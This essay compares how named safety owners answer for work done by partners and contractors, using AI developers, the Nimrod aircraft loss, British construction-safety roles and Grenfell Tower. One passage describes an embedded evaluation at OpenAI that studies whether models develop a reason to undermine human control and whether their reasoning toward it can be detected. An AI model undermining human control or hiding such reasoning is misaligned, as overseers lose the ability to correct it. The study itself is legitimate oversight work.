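A company that follows this model makes the people who can give orders responsible for preventing harm. The head of research can't say that safety is somebody else's job, and the chief risk officer doesn't have to answer for work that other people direct. At the invented developer, whoever runs the evaluation team would own the risk, and the head of safety would have the supporting and monitoring role. This meets the control objection better than naming one owner, because each person answers for work they control.

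The model also gives a reason to doubt that one person should be both chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone who directs research fits the code's description of an owner. If that person is also the main monitor, the company needs another executive to monitor independently. Anthropic may have one, since its Responsible Scaling Officer does not have to be the independent monitor under the code.

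Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which covers much of the power to spend and some of the power to inspect. It does not expressly give any of them the power to stop a run. The detailed division of roles is one accepted way to meet the commitment, and a company can adapt it to its own structure.

The code requires companies to assign people but not to publish their names. Commitment 8 barely covers contractors, except for outside auditors. Elsewhere, the code calls for background checks on contractors who could get access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's framework similarly includes screening and regular training for both contractors and employees. Screening reduces the risk that a contractor's employee steals something, but it would not have revealed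 the open network connection in the Irregular tests.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires much less. Large developers of the most advanced models must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own processes. The developer chooses those practices, so it could appoint one officer, three committees or no one, provided that it described the arrangement and kept to it. Section 6 of OpenAI's framework is an example of what one company considers sufficient.

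SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require a developer to name a responsible individual or to obtain any rights over its suppliers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers. The definition of who is protected mentions only employees, so an engineer at a testing contractor who noticed an open connection could not safely assume they were covered.

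The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is looser still. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and others reported that the companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that no court can enforce the agreement. None of these measures requires a company to name an individual who answers for safety, and none obviously extends to a contractor. But the auditor and the committee would add people who can ask questions, which is more than SB 53 requires.

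### A partner that went ahead

A safety post inside a company is of little use when a partner makes the risky decision. In 2022, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to prevent a wider launch.

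Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small trials of Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. OpenAI's statement in the original article defended its safety record in general terms but did not address the Indian test.

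The board nominally had the power to decide, but Microsoft had the model, the search engine and the users. The board's refusal would have mattered only if Microsoft had asked for approval, or if OpenAI could have cut off access. Nobody seems to have suffered serious harm from the trial, and Microsoft may have thought it too small to need approval. This is a common way for approval rules to fail, because the people who want to go ahead also judge whether the rule applies.

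Anthropic's officer could help prevent a repeat, since the policy gives deployment partnerships as its example of a contract to review. The officer could insist on a clause that required approval for every trial with real users, however small, and allowed Anthropic to withdraw the model. But the officer would review the contract's wording before the work began, so Anthropic would still need a way to find out what the partner was doing months later.

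### The $787.50 batch of images

Smaller suppliers can be harder to see than large partners. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine described OpenAI's work with Sama, a company whose staff in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total.

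OpenAI and the workers gave quite different accounts of the job. OpenAI told Time it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and decline tasks without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material was limited. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental-health support. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

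In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Some carried OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape, bestiality or graphic violence. Sama said that after the work started, OpenAI had sent additional instructions mentioning illegal categories. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images of child abuse and that there had been a "miscommunication". OpenAI had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

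After Sama's staff in East Africa raised the alarm, the company ended the pilot and cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. According to Sama, the employees who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper checks, and it dismissed some of them.

Anthropic and Irregular later called their own failure a "misunderstanding". In both that case and the Sama case, each company had its own people and procedures, but nobody made sure that both sides understood the instructions the same way. Sama was also the one that stopped the work. OpenAI had paid for a task whose results it could not safely look at, so it depended on people in Nairobi to object.

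Today's safety posts probably would not have caught this. Anthropic's officer reviews "major" contracts, and a batch of images costing less than $800 would hardly count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers" to protect its most capable models from theft and tampering, but a labelling firm could pass every security check and still misread an instruction. Price is a poor guide to which contracts a safety owner should see. It would be better to ask what the supplier will handle, whether the work can hurt anyone, and who will notice if it goes wrong. The practices that Anthropic set in August for one kind of supplier, outside testers, follow this approach.

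### Who checks the owner

A safety owner can also do the job badly, or give way to a chief executive who wants to release a model. Anthropic's policy provides for two outside checks. In one, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This review could show whether the officer gave the approvals the policy required, but it deliberately does not assess whether the decisions were good.

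Outside experts can also review the Risk Reports themselves, including the reasoning and the overall level of risk. This review is required only when a report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Its approval matters because a company that chooses its own reviewers can usually find lenient ones.

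Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a period, so they don't have to rely on a finished report. Anthropic has an agreement of this kind with METR, and OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo spending four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz explains that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its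 conclusions.

The limits on whom the assessors can talk to are more troubling. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

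OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. That is better than a ban, but an employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. An assessor would also be most likely to learn from internal messages who knew about a problem and when. Without access to those messages, Apollo can learn a good deal about OpenAI's models but much less about whether its safety leaders are doing their jobs.

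OpenAI presents the pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilot, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the chosen assessors are credible.

Assessors need independence as well as access. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. It also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A large consultancy is a difficult case under these rules. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Accenture assessed Anthropic, it would be judging a product it earns money by installing for clients, and a harsh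 finding could reduce its sales.

Accenture could answer that it has annual revenue of around $70 billion and does not depend on any one AI developer. A literal reading of Anthropic's rules might allow Accenture to do the assessment, since it is far from entirely dependent on AI companies and a sales partnership is not clearly a financial interest in Anthropic. But Accenture's size is less reassuring if the partners who sell Claude can influence the people who write the assessment. At a minimum, Accenture would need to keep the two groups apart and disclose what it earns from Anthropic.

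Small specialist organisations, by contrast, depend on the developers they assess. Apollo does not install OpenAI's products for clients, but it has worked with OpenAI on several research projects, and its researchers need access to unreleased models. OpenAI can decline to renew a four-month pilot without giving a reason. A guaranteed term, or a funder other than the developer, would make it easier for an assessor to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

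## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case divided among a ministry and two contractors

An independent assessor is of little use if it signs off work it has not read, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

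Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, summarised the physical cause as leaking fuel meeting an exposed hot pipe. The fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling. The aircraft's makers had created the danger in stages, by fitting a hot-air duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

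Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft XV230. Much of his Review therefore concerns how three organisations together produced a safety case that missed it.

### Who did what

According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed the work, accepted what BAE produced and carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

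The ministry delegated authority over airworthiness, or fitness to fly, down a chain of officers through letters of delegation. For the Nimrod, the chain led to Group Captain George Baber, the project team leader. He was the nearest thing the aircraft had to a safety owner, but he also had to find savings, keep an ageing fleet flying beyond its planned retirement and support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

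Baber's team handed management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. Haddon-Cave found that Baber and Wing Commander Michael Eagles, who headed the team's air vehicle section, gave the work much less personal attention than they should have. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan. It also did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the result.

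Delegating the work was not wrong in itself, since nobody running a whole fleet could personally assess every hazard. But Baber still had to know whether the work was good enough to accept. He was in a stronger position than many safety owners who depend on contractors, because his team was BAE's customer, received its reports and could refuse to sign them off. His lack of direct control over the work is therefore only a limited defence.

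### How the safety case passed

When BAE handed over its work, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including the hot duct, listed as Hazard H73. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended that somebody do further work.

An incomplete list of hazards need not be dangerous if everyone knows it is incomplete, but at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

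QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team signed it off too, and later rated the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable", although Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. He called the rupture of a duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 a missed "wake up call".

Baber acknowledged a mistake at the inquest. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that a correct hazard assessment could have identified the risk. The team had categorised hazards at a meeting in August 2004. He said that if the team had known then what it knew later, it would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly.

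Each party could have felt reassured. The project team had a report from BAE, the company that knew the aircraft best, and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, had raised no objection. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, so it could suppose that detailed checking was the project team's job. BAE could expect both of them to review its work, though that does not excuse misleading them. All three also tended to assume that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, which made the safety case look like paperwork.

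QinetiQ's involvement probably made matters worse. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team "outsourced its thinking", and QinetiQ's second signature looked like assurance even though the signatory had examined nothing. Without an adviser, the team would at least have known that nobody else was checking BAE's work.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to be an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to question what it is buying. Somebody could have asked how many hazards remained open and checked the answer against the reports, without repeating BAE's analysis. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes his regret that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked such questions. But buyers lose the ability to question their contractors when they contract out the work that taught them what to ask, and the British Armed Forces Federation quotes the Review's warning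 that the ministry's ability to do so was declining.

### The ten people the Review criticised

Accident investigators usually avoid assigning blame, but Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he did so only when their conduct fell well below what one could reasonably have expected at the time, given their rank and role, and when he thought naming them was fair and in the public interest. This standard is close to the reasonable-steps test, with some allowance for ordinary mistakes.

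Three of the ten people Haddon-Cave criticised were BAE managers: the chief airworthiness engineer, the leader of the safety case task, and Eric Prince, the flight systems and avionics manager. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported Haddon-Cave's finding that Prince was prepared to let the customer be misled about how complete the work was. Haddon-Cave also criticised Baber, Eagles and the safety manager on the project team.

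At QinetiQ, he named Martyn Mahy, who managed the task, and Colin Blagrove, who was responsible for technical assurance. Mahy had signed off BAE's reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them. The other two were General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who led the ministry's logistics organisation one after the other while the three parties prepared most of the safety case.

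BAE Systems apologised the day after the Haddon-Cave report was published. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes. This was milder than Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE had deliberately withheld information.

### Were the cuts more to blame?

The main objection to naming these people is that the ministry had made their jobs very hard to do well. Haddon-Cave himself supplied most of the evidence for this. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the deeper causes "organizational and managerial".

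The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* traces them to a 1998 defence review. The ministry merged the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force into one organisation. Its head set a target of cutting costs by 20 percent, or £1.863 billion, by 2005–06. The ministry moved responsibility for equipment to about 100 project teams, removed layers of management above them and contracted more work out to industry. It also abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits.

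As part of these changes, the ministry removed the two-star tier, roughly the level of a major general, from the chain of airworthiness delegation above Baber. He told the Review that he felt "abandoned" and that his superiors at times gave him too little supervision. A former senior RAF officer recalled that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to master their budgets instead.

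The ministry had received a warning, too. In July 1998 an airworthiness team reported that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its usual activity with far fewer people, and called for "highly attentive" management. The team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave treated these pressures as a significant cause of the loss. He wrote that they went some way to "explaining (whilst not excusing)" the failures of Baber and Eagles to check the work. He also held Cowan and Pledger particularly responsible for the years of cuts and reorganisation, which had made such failures more likely. But he rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier" attitude to safety, saying that the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure.

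One critic of the Nimrod Review thinks Haddon-Cave began his account too late. The web page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the failures to a policy that the RAF's supply branch developed in 1987. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that the direct airworthiness budget was cut by 28 percent three times in a row from 1991, under a chief engineer whom Haddon-Cave praised. If each cut applied to what the previous one left, together they removed over 60 percent of the budget. The critic argues that Cowan's savings had little or no effect on airworthiness.

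These pages present one side of a long dispute, so their figures should be read with some caution. If the figures are right, Haddon-Cave was too hard on Cowan and Pledger and too easy on their predecessors. But earlier cuts would not excuse BAE for misleading its customer or QinetiQ for signing off reports it had not read. The cuts are a better defence for Baber, because he had less time and support than he needed. Even so, he could have told his superiors that his team could not properly check the safety case, or refused to accept it until somebody had checked it.

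Haddon-Cave seems broadly right to have blamed both the organisation and individuals. If he had blamed only the organisation, the next team leader would have had little reason to read the reports. Blaming only Baber and Eagles would have let the ministry replace them and keep a system in which their successors were likely to fail in the same way.

### Named commanders who answer for risk to life

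The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The ministry created the Authority in April 2010, in response to the Review, to regulate military flying. The Authority is part of the ministry but separate from the people who operate and buy the aircraft.

The ministry also adopted a system of aviation duty holders, named commanders who answer personally for risk to life from military flying. *RA 1020*, the Military Aviation Authority regulation that defines their job, makes them legally accountable for the safe operation, maintenance and continuing airworthiness of aircraft in service. They owe a personal duty of care to the people under their command, others who take part in their flying and members of the public it may affect.

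There are three levels of duty holder. The head of each armed service is automatically a senior duty holder, who must make sure that safety management has enough resources and that aircrew and engineers have the right training and equipment. Operating duty holders, the next level down, are two-star officers with flying experience who own the safety case for each type of aircraft in their area. Delivery duty holders, usually station commanders, are closest to the daily flying.

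The senior duty holder appoints the operating and delivery duty holders by name, and they must formally accept the post. The regulator checks that each has suitable training and experience. Either can take a concern directly to the duty holder above, and the whole chain answers to the defence secretary. A duty holder therefore always has someone to report to, which Baber felt he no longer had.

Duty holders have a clear power to stop work, and sometimes a duty to use it. They should stop routine flying if they identify a risk to life that is not "demonstrably" tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The second condition broadly means that reducing the risk further would take far more money or effort than the benefit justified. "Demonstrably" means that the people who want to keep flying have to show that the risk is acceptable. Under that rule, a possible fire that nobody had classified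 should have been a reason to stop or restrict flying until somebody assessed it.

Other commanders are not allowed to direct duty holders on safety or try to influence them. But duty holders are often commanders themselves, and may want the same flights to go ahead for reasons unrelated to safety. The regulation describes the tension between safety and delivery as "beneficial", which it can be if an outsider notices when delivery repeatedly takes priority over safety.

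The power to stop covers routine flying. In a military operation, a commander may send an aircraft beyond the limits in its safety case, but then takes on the risk and must be ready to justify the decision. The regulation suggests that such an exception should normally last no more than 72 hours. If the duty holder seriously disagrees, the dispute can go to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. This exception would not have covered XV230's fire risk, which came from the aircraft's design and was present on ordinary flights.

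### Suppliers outside the chain

Duty holders still rely on many people who do not work for them. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1032* covers the organisations, inside and outside defence, that supply duty holders with aviation services. A duty holder has to identify these organisations, tell them about their responsibilities and challenge anything they do that could undermine the safety case. Another named official is personally accountable for the airworthiness of the aircraft's design. When an accredited organisation does the maintenance, the duty holder is accountable only for overseeing the work, including the standard of what the organisation returns, and for making sure it meets its contract.

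This arrangement is a compromise that the regulator had trouble settling. In June 2015, the Military Aviation Authority (2015) amended the regulation to emphasise safe operation over airworthiness and maintenance, because duty holders had "no authority over the standards" of that work. Within two months, it restored the old text because it had made the change without proper consultation, which left the objection unanswered. The current text keeps duty holders accountable for airworthiness and maintenance, though the limit on contracted maintenance partly addresses the objection.

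The present version is better than the June 2015 one because a duty holder who must oversee the maintenance contractor has a reason to read its report and question it. A duty holder who answered only for operations could treat that report much as the Nimrod team treated BAE's. It would still be unfair to judge the duty holder as though he had done the maintenance himself, particularly if the contractor had hidden a fault.

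The regulation is also more realistic about money than most such schemes. Duty holders can ask for extra funds to reduce a risk, and they must be shown, in good time, any proposed saving that might harm safety. If they object to what a support organisation is doing, the objection should be recorded in the annual budget process and remain visible to the regulator. Only a named person of at least two-star rank, or the civilian equivalent, may overrule it there. Even then, the duty holder does not have to accept the resulting risk.

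This does not give the duty holder a budget, but it identifies anyone who refuses the money. If the same rule had applied in 2002, Baber could have recorded an objection that his team lacked the staff to check the safety case, and a named senior officer would have had to reject it.

The ministry has since limited how much accountability it can contract out. Under rules from the Ministry of Defence (2025), only Crown servants can hold delegated safety authority for buying equipment, although a contractor's employee can still be a safety manager. A contractor may therefore do much of the work, but an official must answer for accepting it.

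### Whether it works

Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, credits the Nimrod Review with helping to create a stronger and more accountable safety culture, but this is an organisation's view of its own reform. A fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to duty holders because the ministry was also retiring old aircraft and changing its regulations.

The RAF paused air-cadet gliding in April 2014 over doubts about the gliders' airworthiness, which is better evidence that people will stop flying. A reply from the Ministry of Defence (2017) to an information request mentions a regulator's audit of the gliders' airworthiness management in December 2013, a possible second audit two years later, and duty-holder notes from 2015 that approved limited numbers of repaired gliders for flight. But cadet gliders are much easier to ground than aircraft that troops in Afghanistan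 rely on, so the episode does not show what a duty holder would do under the pressure the Nimrod team faced.

Duty holders cannot easily guard against dangers that only a supplier knows about, as the death of Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham showed. In November 2011, the ejection seat of his parked Red Arrows jet fired and its main parachute failed to open. The seat's manufacturer, Martin-Baker, had known that over-tightening a bolt could stop the parachute from opening but had not warned the RAF. It later pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and in 2018 a judge fined it £1.1 million. A duty holder can challenge a supplier's decision only after learning of it, so the ministry needs a contract that obliges the manufacturer to report such dangers, and someone who regularly asks whether it has found any.

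## British construction law: three versions of a named safety coordinator

Since 1995, British law has required building clients, who may hire several designers and dozens of contractors, to appoint someone to coordinate safety while the project is still being designed. For twenty years, these coordinators had no power comparable to that of RAF duty holders, who can ground their aircraft. The government has replaced the post twice.

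The idea of a named safety coordinator came from a 1992 European directive, which required clients to appoint a "coordinator for health and safety matters". Griffiths explains in *Planning supervisor* that British lawmakers invented the planning supervisor to fill this role. The British rules are called the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, or CDM, and most are enforced by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

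### The planning supervisor (1994)

Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 1994*, the planning supervisor had to ensure, as far as was reasonably practicable, that designs took proper account of the safety of the people who would build and clean the structure. The supervisor also had to take reasonable steps to make designers cooperate, be ready to advise the client and contractors, and ensure that the client received a file of safety information when the work ended.

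The client appointed the planning supervisor. The client had to be reasonably satisfied that the supervisor was competent and would have adequate resources, according to *Review of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations*, a 2005 summary by the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. But the supervisor did not hold the project's budget and could not reject a drawing, while the principal contractor, the firm in charge of the site, could give directions to the other contractors. The 1994 Regulations reflect this difference in their headings, "Requirements on planning supervisor" and "Requirements on and powers of principal contractor".

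For *They don’t plan and they don’t supervise*, the trade magazine Building interviewed several people who had worked as planning supervisors. Brian Jefferson, who had set up a planning supervision section at Sunderland council, said his staff had no power to demand information. They also charged other council departments for their work, which gave those departments a reason to avoid using them. He said that 95 percent of jobs had no risk assessment feeding into the design.

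Michael Stott, a planning supervisor in the London borough of Southwark, visited a block of flats where a contractor had been working for weeks. He found one portable toilet, no hard hats and no first-aider, although the safety plan looked acceptable on paper. He explained the rules to the contractor and sent the client a report, which was about all he could do. Stott said designers had produced safer designs on the few occasions when a client had brought him in early enough.

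These are a few people's recollections, but HSE came to a similar view. HSE's *Consultation on replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* (2014) lists "the failure of the planning supervisor role" among the concerns that had led it to revise the 1994 rules, along with bureaucracy, complexity and too little attention to clients, but does not quantify the failure. A large survey that HSE had commissioned before the change, *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, asked about costs and attitudes. Complying cost no group more than 2 percent of a project's value, and respondents were generally positive about the results, though they complained of bureaucracy. HSE therefore had good reason to think the post was weak, but no measure of how many accidents it had prevented or failed to prevent.

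### The CDM coordinator (2007)

Under the 2007 version, the coordinator was meant to influence projects through the client. The client appointed a CDM coordinator for any project expected to last more than 30 days or take more than 500 person-days of work, and the coordinator's first duty was to advise the client. A client can change the budget or dismiss an architect, so an adviser the client listens to may achieve a good deal without giving orders.

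The regulation *General duties of CDM co-ordinators* also required coordinators to collect information about hazards, pass it to designers and contractors, and prepare the safety file. They had to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that designers met their own duties. They still had no authority over the design, the project's money or the site.

Metherall and Jones (2014) describe a 2014 case, *MWH UK Ltd v Wise*, in which a court explained how it would judge such a person. MWH, the coordinator, had failed to advise its client properly about the risk of asbestos and the lack of an asbestos survey. The judge expected a coordinator to know enough to tell whether somebody had addressed the hazards, but not to assess them in detail. That seems a fair standard for someone who cannot give orders, since MWH could have noticed the missing survey and told the client without anyone's permission.

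HSE evaluated the new rules earlier than usual because ministers had promised Parliament a prompt review. It ran a pilot in 2009, then a main study that combined a large questionnaire with interviews, focus groups and workshops. An industry working group and HSE inspectors also contributed. *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* was fairly favourable. It found that design, management and site practices had improved between 2006 and 2010, and that respondents rated the benefits above the costs.

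The evaluation was less favourable about the coordinator. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014), the impact assessment for the next set of rules, says that clients often appointed coordinators too late for them to do much. Many coordinators never became part of the project team, and other people saw them as producers of paperwork. RHSS Ltd's *Recession has made CDM clients king* (2012), a blog post about the evaluation, reports that some coordinators had also become less willing to challenge clients in the economic downturn. An adviser who depends on a client for the next job has an obvious reason to avoid challenging that client.

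The case against the coordinator was weaker than the size of the evaluation might suggest. HSE acknowledged in its consultation that people had expressed this view only "partly" in the evaluation and more clearly in one-to-one discussions. The coordinator also had some success. HSE's *London 2012* examined nine Olympic construction projects through interviews and a workshop, and found that the same regulations had worked well there. It credited the client's influence, early planning and the early involvement of contractors. The Olympic client was unusually powerful and committed to safety, so its coordinators had much more support than most.

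### The principal designer (2015)

HSE responded by giving the duty to somebody who already had control. Since April 2015, a client with more than one contractor on a project has had to appoint a principal designer, a designer in control of the phase before construction. This is usually a firm, such as the lead architect or engineer. The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor that phase, use the design to remove or reduce risks where reasonably practicable, ensure that other designers comply, and pass information to the principal contractor.

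| Post | Appointed by | Control of design | Control of money | Control of site work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning supervisor (1994) | Client | Could advise | None over the project budget | None |
| CDM coordinator (2007) | Client, on larger projects | Could advise and press designers to comply | None over the project budget | None |
| Principal designer (2015) | Client, if there is more than one contractor | Yes | Client still sets the budget | None; the principal contractor runs the site |

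HSE said the "fundamental differences" between the principal designer and the earlier coordinator were control and influence over the design. Suppose an architect has put heavy ventilation equipment at the edge of a roof, where workers might fall while servicing it. A coordinator who noticed the risk could write to the architect and copy in the client, while a principal designer can move the equipment. The principal designer will also be involved from the first sketch, whereas the coordinator might arrive after the client had applied for planning permission.

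HSE also expected the change to save money. It estimated that an average project would save £578 of the median £3,150 cost of coordination, because a designer would already have information that a separate coordinator had to collect. About 140 respondents supplied the data on coordinators' costs, and HSE consulted the industry about which tasks would become cheaper. It estimated total savings of about £23 million a year across non-domestic projects worth more than £200,000. HSE based this forecast on time saved and did not estimate how many injuries the change would prevent.

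The consultation drew 1,427 responses. According to Nabarro's *The end of an independent CDM coordinator*, 52 percent of respondents supported the principal designer role. More than 500 responses came from CDM coordinators, whose jobs were at stake. Construction Management reported that only a quarter of them supported the general ideas behind the changes, so support among the other respondents was probably higher than 52 percent.

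Coordinators had an interest in the outcome, but some of the objections were good. Nabarro noted doubts about whether designers had the "appetite" for the job. Metherall and Jones thought many would be unwilling or unable to do what the court had expected of MWH, and SHP's *CDM revision* (2014) warned of a heavy burden. HSE itself came to assume that 40 percent of compliant projects would still pay an outside party to coordinate safety in the first year, falling to 20 percent from the third, so those projects might end up with much the same adviser as before.

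The change also made the coordinator less independent. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Who can be a planning supervisor?* had already warned clients about losing the objectivity of an independent supervisor. A lead architect who coordinates safety has to judge their own drawings, perhaps with a deadline approaching. HSE was probably right to accept this, because an independent coordinator who joins late and whom others can ignore provides very little assurance. But a client with a dangerous project would still benefit from paying someone outside the design team to examine the design.

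### What the accident record can and cannot show

In 2000/01, 105 construction workers died in accidents in Great Britain, the most in over a decade. Deaths averaged 53 a year from 2007/08 to 2011/12, and 44 a year from 2009/10 to 2013/14. Annual deaths therefore fell by more than half while clients were appointing planning supervisors and coordinators whom HSE considered ineffective.

The fall in deaths doesn't show whether those posts helped, because other factors could also have reduced deaths. Deaths would probably have dropped somewhat after such a bad year anyway. Ministers called the industry to a summit in 2001 and threatened it with more regulation, and the larger firms then improved a great deal. The recession after 2008 reduced the amount of building. The government also introduced separate rules on working at height.

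Other rules changed along with the posts. The 2007 regulations put more emphasis on clients and on checking competence. In 2015 the government removed the explicit competence rules, extended the regulations to homeowners and required coordination on many more small projects. No group of sites kept the old post while similar sites tried the new one. By 2014, two-thirds or more of deaths occurred on sites with fewer than 15 workers, and any job below the 2007 threshold had no coordinator.

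The complaints are better evidence than the death rate. The government changed the title, rewrote the duties and brought the post closer to the client, yet practitioners and HSE made much the same complaints about the second version as about the first, that coordinators were appointed late and had too little influence. In the exceptions, somebody had given the coordinator access or influence that the title did not provide. Phil Young, who sometimes acted as a planning supervisor, worked for a contractor, and according to Building, this gave him some of the clout he needed. Stott got results when he started early, and the Olympic coordinators had a strong client.

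### Grenfell Tower

All three posts mainly protect people who work on a building. On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside, largely through cladding panels with a flammable polyethylene core, which contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. The project had a CDM coordinator, the consultancy Artelia, but that role covered hazards in the building work. The Building Regulations covered whether the finished wall could spread a fire, and they had no equivalent post.

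In its Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outer wall thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

The client was the Tenant Management Organisation, which managed the borough's council housing and relied on the professionals it had hired. In November 2014 its project manager emailed the main contractor, Rydon, to ask about the cladding's fire resistance, mentioning an earlier fire at Lakanal House in south London that had killed six people. She seems to have received no written answer.

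Studio E, the architect, looked to the cladding specialist and the fire engineer for expertise on the wall. The Inquiry held that the architect had to determine whether the materials complied with the regulations, whoever had suggested them.

Rydon's contract to design and build the refurbishment made it responsible for the design, but it left the design work to its cladding subcontractor, Harley Facades, and to Studio E. The Inquiry found that Rydon had not made sure these firms understood who was responsible for what. Harley paid little attention to fire safety because it believed that others, and ultimately the council's building control department, would ensure the design was safe.

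The fire engineer, Exova, said in a 2013 report that the refurbishment would not make fire spread worse on the outside of the building, and that a later version of the report would confirm this. Exova never produced that version. Rydon did not keep Exova properly involved after taking over the project, and the rest of the team carried on without the analysis. Building control, the last check, approved the work.

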